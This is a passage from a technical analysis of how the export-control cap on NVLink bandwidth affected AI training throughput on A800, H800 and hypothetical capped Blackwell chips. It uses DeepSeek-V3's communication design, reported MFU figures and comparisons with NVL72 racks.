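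The table shows the estimated effect of these measures, based on the model's width of 7,168. It gives the amount of data a GPU sends over InfiniBand for each token in each expert layer, counting all four exchanges of the forward and backward passes. The estimates assume that one in eight of the chosen nodes is the token's own and that the NIC delivers 40 GB/s.

| How the tokens travel | Data per token and layer | Time on the NIC |
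|---|---|---|
| One copy per expert, BF16 | 401 KB | 10.0 µs |
| One copy per node, random experts, BF16 | 266 KB | 6.6 µs |
| One copy per node, at most four nodes, BF16 | 201 KB | 5.0 µs |
| The same with FP8 dispatch | 151 KB | 3.8 µs |

At the measured speed of the run, each GPU spent about 10.6 microseconds in total per token per layer. Without the savings, expert traffic would have taken about as long as everything else, which is similar to the 1:1 ratio that DeepSeek reports. This may be a coincidence, because DeepSeek does not explain how it arrived at that ratio. With all the savings, expert traffic keeps the NIC busy for a little over a third of the time, which makes it more believable that the GPUs rarely waited for that traffic.

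Sending one copy per node saves the most, and it requires a fast link inside the node. The node limit and FP8 each cut the remaining traffic by about a quarter.

### The cores that handled communication

DeepSeek reserved up to 20 of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors for communication. That is about 15% of the H800's total, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives as 132, the same as an H100's. DeepSeek complains that the matrix units on the reserved multiprocessors, which do most of the arithmetic in training, sat unused.

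The cores worked as ten channels. In the dispatch, some threads sent data over InfiniBand, others passed arriving data on to NVLink, and others received it at its destination. In the combine, the threads reversed these steps and added up results along the way. They also moved data between network buffers and the buffers the model reads, placed each token where its expert would read it, and converted number formats.

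Most of these jobs would also exist on a cluster of H100s, where the experts would still be on several nodes and NVLink and InfiniBand would still be separate networks, so the 15% shouldn't be attributed to slow NVLink. A faster NVLink would carry the forwarded vectors sooner, but something would still have to receive them from the network, work out where they belong, forward them, and add up the results.

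DeepSeek's requests to chip makers fit this reading. Its engineers ask for a separate processor to take over the forwarding and copying, and for one interface that covers both networks.

The number of cores needed for communication also depends on the software. Nvidia's later library uses about four cores for the same kind of exchange, which suggests that DeepSeek needed most of its 20 because its software was a first version. If overlapping communication with computation doubles the speed of a run with a 1:1 ratio between the two, and losing the 20 cores slows computation by the full 15%, training is still about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without overlap.

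### Did the design make sense only on H800s?

In January 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in his newsletter Stratechery that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". He thought that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a bigger cluster and far fewer optimizations. He singled out the 20 communication cores, which DeepSeek had programmed in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia GPUs.

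Others used the argument to assess whether DeepSeek had told the truth about its chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Thompson's point strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. It adds that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s, because the US never allowed their sale to China. *DeepSeek Debates*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s.

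Thompson describes the H800's limitation as a lack of "memory bandwidth", but the cap slowed only NVLink, the link between chips. His argument therefore depends on which decisions DeepSeek made because NVLink was slow.

The best evidence that the bandwidth cap affected DeepSeek-V3's training is that DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. The slowdown formula supports their explanation, since it predicts that a dense layer of DeepSeek-V3's width, split across eight GPUs without overlapping communication and computation, would take about 28% longer on an H800 than on an H100. But A.X K1's developers also trained without tensor parallelism on H200s, which have uncapped bandwidth, and DeepSeek used four-way tensor parallelism to serve the finished model on H800s.

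DualPipe addresses a delay that the cap on chip-to-chip bandwidth did not cause. It overlaps computation with communication between nodes, which is slow because it crosses InfiniBand. H100 clusters have the same 400 Gb/s NICs. If DeepSeek had run the same layout on H100s, transfers between nodes would have taken just as long and DualPipe would have been just as useful.

Thompson could reply that DeepSeek chose this layout because of the cap, and that with a fast NVLink it would have kept each token's experts inside one node. Some developers do keep expert traffic inside the node. *AdNanny* (2026), for example, describes fine-tuning a DeepSeek model on 248 GPUs with eight-way expert parallelism inside each node and a 31-stage pipeline.

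But putting all 256 experts on eight GPUs would also have cut DeepSeek's communication time on H800s. The expert traffic would take about 1.2 microseconds per token and layer over the capped NVLink, compared with 3.8 over InfiniBand. DeepSeek used the slower network anyway, probably because of memory limits. With 16 pipeline stages and only eight GPUs per group of experts, each GPU would need about 74 GB just for the weights and gradients of DualPipe's two groups of layers, nearly all of an H800's memory. A longer pipeline would reduce that but increase idle time. An H100 also has 80 GB, so the same tradeoff would apply.

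Node-limited routing fits the argument even less. It reduces InfiniBand traffic by using NVLink more, which helps most where NVLink is much faster than the NIC, so it suits the uncapped H100 better. An H100 could even use a stricter limit of two nodes. With eight experts on two nodes, a GPU would have to forward about four copies of each arriving vector. The H800's NVLink can keep up with only 3.2, while the H100's could manage about seven. If the cap affected this part of the design, it kept DeepSeek from saving more network traffic, assuming the model would have tolerated a two-node limit.

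DeepSeek later dropped its limit on how many nodes a token's experts could be on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, reports that engineers redesigned the division of work to keep training efficient without the limit. Faster hardware may have made the limit unnecessary, or better software alone may have done so.

Developers with uncapped chips have also adopted parts of the approach. Tao and colleagues usually keep each group of experts within a node. To scale beyond that, they offer the second version of DeepSeek's communication library as an option for groups that span nodes, and they used it on B300s in a short test with a 2.38-trillion-parameter model.

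Thompson's argument about motives is stronger. A lab that can buy as many H100s as it wants has less reason to write PTX by hand, and he may be right that it would have bought more chips instead. But a shortage of H100s would give a lab the same incentive as a limit on bandwidth. The design shows that DeepSeek was short of something, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek lacked NVLink bandwidth or used H800s. The 160 GB/s that DeepSeek reports for its NVLink is more direct evidence, since an H100 should reach more than twice that speed, but the figure comes from DeepSeek itself.

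A faster NVLink would matter more for a design that DeepSeek published in 2026. It combines the expert layer's transfers and arithmetic in a single program that handles a few experts at a time, so that one group computes while the next group's tokens arrive. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, communication adds no time if the chip does no more than 6,144 operations for each byte that its link can carry. At peak FP8 speed, the H100 does about 4,400 operations per byte of NVLink bandwidth, which is below the limit. The H800 does about 9,900, which is above it, although it would fall just below the limit at 60% of its peak speed. With a 400 Gb/s NIC, the figure is nearly 40,000 for either chip.

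### What a dense model can do instead

A dense model has no experts to spread across the cluster. With DeepSeek's 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, each GPU would hold 25 billion of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, and the weights and gradients alone would take about 150 GB. Developers can add pipeline stages, but they still use tensor parallelism for most large dense models. On an H800, the remedy for the slower links is then to overlap tensor parallelism's data transfers with computation.

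Nvidia's Megatron-LM software can overlap the backward pass's data transfers with computation. Researchers disagree about how much communication time this hides, but measurements by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, who developed Domino, suggest it hides little. On a single server of eight H100s, turning on the overlap made GPT-3 models train only 2% to 5% faster. Communication took 17% of each step in their 13-billion-parameter model, so hiding half of it would have made training about 9% faster.

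Domino goes further by splitting each microbatch by sequences, which can hide nearly all of the communication. It can also split the last weight matrix of each block by columns, but this hides only 50% to 70% because the GPU has to put the pieces back together before the next block. Smaller pieces make the GPU's arithmetic less efficient, and the developers search for the best combination by trial.

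On one server, Domino trained GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters at more than 90% of the speed they would reach with no communication. Its speedup over Megatron-LM was smaller for Llama 2, at 10% to 16%, because Llama 2's way of encoding word positions creates dependencies between the pieces into which Domino splits each batch. Across two and four servers, Llama 2 reached only 60% to 80% of the speed without communication, because part of the traffic crossed InfiniBand.

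Wang and colleagues did not test Domino on H800s, but their measurements suggest that computation could still cover the slower communication there. If communication takes 17 units of time on an H100 and computation takes 83, the same transfers take at most 38 on an H800, less than half the computation time. Microbatch size is a bigger problem. Domino's smallest tests used four sequences per microbatch, because splitting fewer made the pieces too small, but GPUs training very large models often process only one or two at a time.

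ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used a method that works within a single sequence. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. ByteDance first changed the model so that attention and the feed-forward block run side by side on the same input instead of one after the other. In the forward pass, the two can then share one all-gather and one reduce-scatter, while an ordinary layer with sequence parallelism needs two of each.

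Halving the traffic this way would by itself reduce the H800's loss on a GPT-3-sized layer from 18% to about 10%. This alters the model, but Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found no harm in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

DeepSeek's engineers then ran the remaining transfers during the feed-forward block, whose matrix multiplications are the largest in the layer. The software cuts each multiplication into small pieces and sends the results of one while the GPU computes the next. They also separated the sending and receiving of pipeline data, so a slow receive no longer delays a send.

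With all its changes combined, the system trained 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM. That gain includes faster attention code and a better-tuned network, and the paper does not report how much came from hiding the tensor-parallel transfers. The GPUs were of the A100's generation, so they could have been A100s or A800s.

ByteDance later applied similar ideas to mixture-of-experts models. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports 1.88 times the throughput of Megatron-LM for a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 H100-generation GPUs. Besides overlapping transfers with computation, ByteDance's engineers divided the model in ways that required sending less data, and compressed the data that still had to be sent.

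## What throughput A800 and H800 clusters lost

By the layer calculation, a GPT-3-sized model takes about 18% longer to train on an H800 than on an H100, and about 4% longer on an A800 than on an A100. Analysts, journalists and officials also estimated the loss, mostly before anyone had run a large H800 cluster. Several Chinese developers later published the speeds their clusters reached.

### Forecasts from 2023

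On 3 May 2023, Reuters reported that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks, and that it could double some costs. Nvidia had announced the chip six weeks earlier and had not started shipping it in high volumes, according to the story as carried by The Financial Express, *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023). The experts therefore probably based their estimates on the chip's specifications. The story does not name the experts, the tasks or the costs.

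Their range is plausible, since the 18% from the layer calculation falls inside it. The doubled costs are harder to explain by speed alone, because that would require an H100 to spend 80% of each training step waiting for NVLink. Higher chip prices could explain the rest. With an 18% slowdown, a buyer who paid 70% more for each H800 than an American company paid for an H100 would spend twice as much on the same training run.

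Nvidia told Reuters that the controls required products with "an expanding gap between the two markets". The layer calculation is consistent with this, showing a much larger throughput loss for the H800 than for the A800.

In April 2023, Tencent estimated more optimistically that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest AI model from 11 days to four, a 2.75-fold speedup. Reuters does not name the older system or give the number of chips in either one. By the layer calculation, H800s should train a GPT-3-sized model about 2.6 times as fast as the same number of A800s, and H100s about three times as fast. Tencent's estimate would fit a simple upgrade from A800s to H800s, but also many other changes. It describes the benefit of a newer chip, so it is not evidence that the cap reduced throughput only slightly.

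Charlie Chai, a Shanghai analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that AI companies seemed to see the handicap as "relatively small and manageable". His account is second-hand, but the companies were about to spend their own money on the chips.

Tom's Hardware, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report in 2023, gave a far higher estimate, writing that Chinese firms might need three times as many H800s as American firms would need H100s for similar results. It gave no test or calculation. The NVLink cut cannot explain a factor of three, because it can make a training step at most 2.25 times as long. Bigger clusters usually run less efficiently, so making up an 18% loss takes somewhat more than 18% extra chips, but far less than 200%. The estimate may come from a comparison of chip generations, since an H100 does 3.2 times as much arithmetic as an A100.

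In *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100*, a post on the hardware site TechPowerUp, AleksandarK puts the A800 at about 70% of the A100's performance. The post credits the figure to another site, MyDrivers, and names no model, benchmark or method. AleksandarK then estimates the A800's peak arithmetic speed by multiplying the A100's by 0.7, which is a mistake, because Nvidia did not slow the A800's arithmetic.

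A result of 70% is close to the worst possible case, because an A800 cannot fall below two thirds of an A100's speed. It would fall to 70% only if the A100 spent 86% of each training step waiting for NVLink. A benchmark that only moved data between GPUs would give about 67%, so the 70% figure may come from a test of the link rather than from training.

### What officials and buyers thought of the capped chips

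Some US officials had concluded that the cap would not work as intended before any of these estimates appeared. Former government officials told Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, that by December 2022 it was clear inside the Biden administration that continued sales of the A800 and H800 would keep the policy from having its intended impact.

At that time the A800 was new and the H800 was three months from launch, so the officials cannot have seen training results from large clusters of either. Allen's account suggests that they were reacting to the existence of a legal substitute. They had assumed that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip around the limits. Instead, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow the links, while the H800 needed some minor re-engineering.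 If the officials were comparing the A800 with the V100, the policy had failed even if the A800 was a good deal slower than the A100.

Buyers' behaviour is also indirect evidence that the clusters lost little throughput. CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that the capped chips performed so close to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the capped chips were on sale. In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Allen (2025) says industry sources told him that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024, a few months after legal sales of the capped chips ended.

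The timing is consistent with a small or moderate loss of performance. A company that could legally buy an H800 might accept a 20% or 30% slowdown to avoid the risk and expense of smuggled H100s. But the absence of smuggling makes it unlikely that matching one H100 took three H800s, as the press claimed.

### Training runs on A800s

The most informative measurements on capped chips come from *Skywork* (2023), a report on a 13-billion-parameter model that a Chinese team trained on 512 A800s. Each GPU processed 1,873 tokens per second, for an MFU of 56.5%. At that speed, the run's 3.2 trillion tokens would take 38.6 days, and the team reports 39. Either the cluster held that speed for almost the whole run or the team calculated the 39 days from it.

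Before the run, the team trained the same model on the same chips with several ways of dividing the work among them. The fastest layout had 256 data-parallel copies, two pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, and reached an MFU of 56.5%. Splitting each layer between two GPUs instead of using two pipeline stages lowered the MFU to 53.5%, and splitting each layer among four GPUs lowered it to 43.1%.

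These tests allow a rough estimate of how much the cap slowed training. If all the time lost by switching to tensor parallelism was spent waiting for NVLink, the A800s waited for about 24% of each step with four GPUs per layer. An A100's NVLink is 1.5 times as fast and would have removed a third of that wait, so the A800's step would be about 9% longer than an A100's. The same reasoning gives about 2% for two GPUs per layer. Both figures are probably too high, because splitting a layer into smaller pieces also makes the arithmetic less efficient, and a faster link would not fix that.

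The layer calculation predicts that A800s training a model of this width (4,608) would spend 4% of the step waiting with two GPUs per layer and 12% with four. The losses measured in the tests were 5% and 24%. The prediction is close for two GPUs but only half the measured loss for four, so the calculated penalties for narrow models may be too low.

The cap probably did not affect which layout the team chose. With an A100's links, the layout that split each layer across four GPUs would have reached an MFU of about 47%, still well below the 56.5% of the layout without tensor parallelism. A 13-billion-parameter model is small enough to train without tensor parallelism, which avoids nearly all of the cap's effect.

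Larger models leave less choice about how many GPUs share each layer. In *FLM-101B*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe training a model on 192 A800s and enlarging it twice, from 16 billion parameters to 51 billion and then 101 billion. Two GPUs shared each layer in the first stage and four in the later stages. Throughput stayed between 160 and 165 TFLOPS per GPU, or 51% to 53% of the A800's peak. The 101-billion-parameter stage was the fastest, even with four GPUs per layer, which is consistent with the model's large width of 10,240.

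The cluster's average speed over time was a little lower than those speeds. In the last stage, it processed 26.5 billion tokens in 6.54 days, which works out to about 153 TFLOPS per GPU, or 49% of peak. Interruptions may explain the difference.

The highest A800 throughput figure is in *Baichuan 2* (2023), which reports more than 180 TFLOPS, evidently per chip, on 1,024 A800s, or about 58% of peak. The models had 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the developers used tensor parallelism within each server and ZeRO across servers.

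Nvidia's researchers had recommended splitting each layer of a model across all eight GPUs of a server, but other developers used fewer. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) describes a run of about two months on 896 A800s with four GPUs per layer, and states that too much tensor parallelism slows training. *MAP-Neo* (2024) describes training on H800 servers with two GPUs per layer. These developers may have used fewer GPUs per layer because NVLink was slow or because their models did not need the memory of eight, and the reports do not show which reason mattered.

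A100 clusters are the natural comparison:

- Narayanan and colleagues reached 140 TFLOPS per GPU with a GPT-3-sized model on 1,024 A100s, and 163 with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072. These are 45% and 52% of peak.
- *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 126 TFLOPS on 2,240 A100s, falling to 113 on 3,360.
- *ALLaM* (2024), on a family of Arabic and English models, reports 135 to 167 TFLOPS on 128 to 1,024 A100s.

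The A800 runs reached 160 to over 180 TFLOPS, which matched or beat the best of these A100 runs. This does not mean the A800 is as good as the A100, because most of the A800 runs used smaller models and fewer chips than the record A100 runs, and both make high utilization easier. Software had also improved. Skywork's developers used FlashAttention, a fast attention program that did not exist when Narayanan and colleagues ran their tests.

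The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that an A800 reaches only 70% of an A100's performance. If that were true of training, Skywork's model would have run at about 252 TFLOPS on A100s, or 81% of peak, whereas none of the A100 runs above reached 55%.

Jiang and colleagues report an MFU of 55.2% for ByteDance's run on 12,288 GPUs. They do not specify whether the GPUs were A800s, but if they were, this would be the largest result for capped chips.

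### How to read DeepSeek's 43.7%

The main H800 measurement is DeepSeek's. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 432 TFLOPS per GPU, an MFU of 43.7%. They also report lower figures for the same run, 385 TFLOPS and 38.9%.

The two pairs of figures differ in how they count attention. In a language model, attention compares each token only with the tokens before it, so about half of the comparisons in a full table of token pairs are unnecessary, and fast software skips them. The lower figures count only the necessary comparisons, which Zhao and colleagues call causal, and the higher figures count the whole table.

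The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,542 per GPU per second, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that each token takes about 250 billion operations. Multiplying the two gives about 385 TFLOPS per GPU, which matches the lower figure.

Many other developers count the whole table, so the higher figure is the fairer one to compare. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the usual formula, which comes from Google's PaLM model:

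operations per token = 6N + 12LHQT

N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), Q the size of each head and T the sequence length. The second term covers the full table. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters each token uses.

Some developers depart from this formula. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the second term, which was about 2% of the total in that model's training. The choice of peak speed affects the result more. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 TFLOPS on H100s. That is 56% of the official BF16 peak of 989, but 70% of 794.5, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication an H100 can do in practice.

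The choice of peak speed for DeepSeek is the biggest obstacle to a comparison. Zhao and colleagues divide by the BF16 peak, and *Static Batching of Irregular Workloads on GPUs* (2025) reports up to 91% of that peak on an H800 for the matrix multiplications of an expert layer. But DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in FP8, and H100-generation chips multiply FP8 numbers about twice as fast as BF16 numbers. DeepSeek's 432 TFLOPS is only 22% of the 2,000 TFLOPS that *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses as the H100's FP8 peak.

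Neither percentage is a true utilization, because the run mixed the two formats. Tao and colleagues have the same problem with their FP8 runs. They divide by the BF16 peak and call the result a reference figure. Because FP8 shortens the arithmetic, a cluster that uses it can reach a higher MFU by this measure than a BF16 cluster that loses the same number of seconds to communication. DeepSeek's 43.7% therefore makes the H800 look somewhat better than a BF16 run would have.

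The best-known H100 run of the same period is Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a BF16 MFU of 43% on about 8,000 GPUs and 41% on about 16,000, or roughly 425 and 405 TFLOPS per GPU. MFU fell because the total batch stayed the same on twice as many GPUs. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives an MFU of 42.4% on 1,536 H100s.

DeepSeek got about as much useful arithmetic out of each H800 as Meta and Nvidia got out of each H100, so the bandwidth cap did not cause a collapse in performance. The cap may still have reduced throughput. The comparison could hide such a loss because DeepSeek used FP8, trained a mixture-of-experts model without tensor parallelism, and had a quarter or less of the GPUs in Meta's runs.

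Each loss estimate implies a speed at which an H100 would have run DeepSeek's job, which can be compared with actual H100 runs. If the H800 took 10% to 30% longer, as Reuters' experts forecast, an H100 would have reached 475 to 562 TFLOPS, or 48% to 57% of its BF16 peak. Some H100 runs have been that fast, so DeepSeek's result is compatible with the whole range. If the H800 took only 2.5% to 7.5% longer, as estimated for forwarding expert traffic over the capped link, an H100 would have reached about 443 to 464 TFLOPS. If one H100 did the work of three H800s, as has been claimed, it would have reached about 1,300 TFLOPS. That is 31% above its BF16 peak and about two thirds of its FP8 peak, far more than any H100 run covered here achieved.

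Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* lists DeepSeek-V3 at 368 TFLOPS per GPU on 1,024 uncapped H100s, also in FP8. That is 15% below what DeepSeek got from H800s, or 4% below if Nvidia counted only causal attention. An H100 is at least as fast as an H800 in every respect that matters for this job, so the difference must come from software, layout, cluster size or the way each company counted operations. These factors outweigh any effect of the cap, so the comparison cannot show how much throughput the cap took away.

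Nvidia also mentions an MFU of around 50% for the same model on 256 H100s, but with sequences of at least 16,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's operation count assumes 4,096. Longer sequences alone raise MFU, because the attention block then makes up a larger share of the work and GPUs run it quickly. On H100-generation chips, Nvidia measured 553 TFLOPS for the forward pass of attention at 4,096 tokens and 638 at 16,384.

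MFU varies as much among clusters that had no export cap. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% on B300s in steady running, and 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20% to 33% for a 70-billion-parameter model on GH200s, whose GPUs have the same nominal BF16 peak as the H800. A power limit kept the GH200s below that peak, and throughput also changed between phases of the run. These spreads are wider than most estimates of the throughput lost to the cap.

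### The estimates side by side

None of these developers trained the same model with the same software on both a capped chip and its uncapped original, which would isolate the effect of the cap. Skywork's layout tests come closest, because they changed how much communication went over NVLink while keeping the model, chips and batch the same.

The table collects the estimates and the measured speeds. Percentages of peak use the BF16 figure throughout, including for the runs in FP8.

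| Who and when | Chips | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry experts quoted by Reuters, May 2023 | H800 | 10–30% longer on some tasks, some costs possibly doubled | Forecast |
| Tencent, April 2023 | H800 | 11 days cut to 4, against an unnamed older system | Forecast |
| Press claim, 2023 | H800 | Three times as many chips as with H100s | Forecast, no method given |
| MyDrivers, 2023 | A800 | 70% of an A100 | Unclear, no method given |
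| Layer calculation, GPT-3-sized model | H800, A800 | 18% and 4% longer | Calculation |
| Rail-only simulation (2023), extended to slower links | H800 | About 9% longer for a trillion-parameter model | Simulation |
| Skywork layout tests, 2023 | A800 | About 2% longer with two GPUs per layer, 9% with four | Calculation from measurements |
| Skywork-13B, 2023 | 512 A800s | 176 TFLOPS, 56.5% | Measurement |
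| FLM-101B, 2023 | 192 A800s | 160–165 TFLOPS, 51–53% | Measurement |
| Baichuan 2, 2023 | 1,024 A800s | Over 180 TFLOPS, about 58% | Measurement |
| Three A100 reports, 2021–2024 | 128–3,360 A100s | 113–167 TFLOPS, 36–54% | Measurement |
| DeepSeek-V3, published 2025 | 2,048 H800s | 432 TFLOPS, 43.7%, in FP8 | Measurement |
| DeepSeek-V3 run by Nvidia, 2026 | 1,024 H100s | 368 TFLOPS, 37%, in FP8 | Measurement |
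| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | About 8,000 and 16,000 H100s | 425 and 405 TFLOPS, 43% and 41% | Measurement |
| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 1,536 H100s | 419 TFLOPS, 42.4% | Measurement |

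## Where slower chip links cost more

Losses have been mild so far on chips from 2020 and 2022, linked in groups of eight and used mostly for training. A 400 GB/s limit would cause larger losses on faster chips or in larger linked groups. Generating text also uses the links differently from training.

### A Blackwell chip under the 2022 cap

Nvidia's Blackwell generation followed the H100 in 2024 and includes the B200, a chip for eight-GPU servers. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the B200 at 2,250 TFLOPS in BF16 and 1,800 GB/s of NVLink, or 900 GB/s each way. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, give the same computing speed for the B200 and 2,500 TFLOPS for the liquid-cooled chip in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Nvidia never sold a B200 with 400 GB/s of NVLink, because the 2023 rule had already replaced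 the bandwidth test, so its slowdown has to be calculated.

The example here is again the GPT-3-sized layer that takes 18% longer on an H800. The assumptions are also the same: eight GPUs split the layer through tensor parallelism, they compute at 60% of peak, and they don't compute while transferring data.

| | B200 (2,250 TFLOPS) | The same, capped | GB200 chip (2,500 TFLOPS) | The same, capped |
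|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (ms) | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| NVLink transfers (ms) | 0.39 | 1.76 | 0.39 | 1.76 |
| Whole layer (ms) | 2.45 | 3.82 | 2.25 | 3.62 |
| Share of time in transfers | 16% | 46% | 17% | 49% |
| Longer than uncapped | – | 56% | – | 61% |

The layer takes about 60% longer on the capped chip. Its transfers take as long as an H800's, but its arithmetic takes about two milliseconds instead of 4.7. The cap also removes a larger share of the bandwidth, since 400 GB/s is 44% of an H100's NVLink bandwidth but only 22% of a B200's.

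A capped B200 would still finish the layer 1.4 times as fast as an uncapped H100. The H800 was about 2.5 times as fast as an uncapped A100, so buyers would have gained much less from the new generation.

Developers could reduce the loss in the same ways as on the H800. The next table applies the 2,250 TFLOPS figure to several setups.

| Setup | H800 step longer than H100 by | Capped B200 step longer than B200 by |
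|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs per layer, no overlap | 18% | 56% |
| Eight GPUs per layer, backward transfers hidden | 10% | 30% |
| Four GPUs per layer, no overlap | 8% | 26% |
| Two GPUs per layer, no overlap | 3% | 9% |
| Eight GPUs per layer, width 25,600, no overlap | 9% | 29% |

The capped B200 loses about three times as much as the H800 in every row. It makes small groups easier, because it has 192 GB of memory against the H800's 80 GB, so four B200s hold more than eight H800s. Overlapping transfers perfectly with arithmetic could in principle eliminate the delay, since 1.76 milliseconds of transfers would fit within 2.06 milliseconds of arithmetic. But if better software raised the arithmetic to 80% of peak, it would take only 1.55 milliseconds, and the chips would again spend some time waiting for transfers.

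DeepSeek's approach of spreading experts over many nodes would also have less spare NVLink bandwidth. It needs NVLink to forward about two copies of each arriving vector, and an H800 could forward 3.2. Tao and colleagues trained on servers with B300s, a later Blackwell chip, and an 800 Gb/s NIC for each GPU, twice the speed of an H800's. If a capped NVLink on such a server delivered the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek measured, it could forward only 1.6 copies per arriving vector, too few to keep up with the network.

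Nvidia told Reuters that the rules required an "expanding gap between the two markets", which the capped B200 illustrates. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023), the company added that it was offering "as-competitive-as-possible products in each market". A fixed limit widens the gap if each generation computes faster. On this layer, the loss rises from 4% for the A800 to 18% for the H800 and 56% for a capped B200.

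The gap would have kept growing. According to *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation does FP8 arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the GB300, the rack version of the B300, but its links are only 1.67 times as fast. If BF16 speed also rose 3.5 times, the layer's arithmetic would take about half a millisecond. The capped transfers would still take 1.76 milliseconds, too long for any schedule to overlap them fully with the arithmetic.

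### Racks of 72 linked GPUs

The cap barely affected expert traffic on the H800 because most of that traffic crossed InfiniBand, which was equally slow for H100 owners. Nvidia's NVL72 racks changed this. Each rack holds 18 servers with four GPUs each, and nine switch trays connect all 72 GPUs over NVLink at 900 GB/s each way. A group of 64 GPUs, the size DeepSeek used for its experts, fits inside one rack and can exchange its traffic without InfiniBand.

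Sul and colleagues, from Stanford and the software company Cursor, timed the dispatch of tokens to experts on such a rack. With their software it took 559 microseconds among eight GPUs and 638 among 64, only 14% longer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports a similar test by Nvidia. Going from eight GPUs to 64 lengthened the dispatch from 391 to 675 microseconds on a rack, and from 661 to 4,626 on H100 servers, where the larger group has to use InfiniBand.

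The gain for a whole training run is much smaller. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0* gives the June 2026 results of Nebius, a cloud company, for GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model:

| System | GPUs | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 server | 8 | 83.62 |
| GB300 rack | 8 | 75.26 |
| B300 servers | 64 | 23.48 |
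| GB300 rack | 72 | 18.20 |

With eight GPUs, both systems keep all their traffic on NVLink, so the rack's 11% advantage must come from something other than the size of the linked group. In the larger runs, the rack did about 15% more work per GPU, so the wider NVLink accounts for only a few percentage points of that. The comparison slightly understates the rack's advantage, because 72 GPUs are harder to use fully than 64. A model this small also doesn't need its experts spread over many GPUs, so a larger model could gain more from the wider NVLink.

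Nvidia's figures for DeepSeek-V3 show a larger gap but support a similar conclusion. Each GPU in a GB200 rack sustained 1,048 TFLOPS, 2.8 times the 368 of an H100 in eight-GPU servers. Most of that gap comes from the faster chip, since the rack reached 42% of its theoretical BF16 peak and the H100s reached 37% of theirs.

The gap is so narrow because of software. Nvidia writes that before optimization, expert traffic takes about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time inside a rack and 40% to 60% across H100 servers. Overlapping the traffic with computation cuts the H100 figure to below 5%, but it sets aside GPU cores for communication, which makes the matrix multiplications roughly 20% less efficient. Inside a rack, the overlap isn't needed, and the bottleneck moves to the CPU, which cannot issue work to the GPUs fast enough.

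Software matters as much on the racks. Sul and colleagues found that in nearly half of their tests, a plain program built from standard libraries beat every specialized one, because engineers had designed those for slower networks. On 512 GB300s, their own program trained Cursor's model 1.41 times as fast as the previous program, which relied on DeepSeek's library. An early comparison of racks with ordinary servers may therefore reflect differences in the programs more than differences in the links. Tao and colleagues also warn against directly comparing results from 72-GPU racks with those from their own eight-GPU servers.

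A 400 GB/s cap would slow training far more inside a rack than it did in H800 clusters. If waiting for expert traffic takes 20% of the step at 900 GB/s each way, cutting the links to the cap's 200 GB/s each way makes the step 70% longer when communication doesn't overlap with computation. The equivalent estimate for the H800 was 2.5% to 7.5%. The 70% is probably too high, because part of the 20% is copying and signalling that a slower link would not lengthen.

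Better software would not remove the problem. Sul and colleagues' program, which already overlaps communication with computation, runs the forward pass of one expert layer with the dimensions of the open model Kimi K2.7 in 1.3 milliseconds on 64 GPUs with 2,048 tokens each. At 200 GB/s, the two exchanges alone would take at least 1.7 milliseconds, even if the dispatch used 8-bit numbers, so the layer would take at least a third longer.

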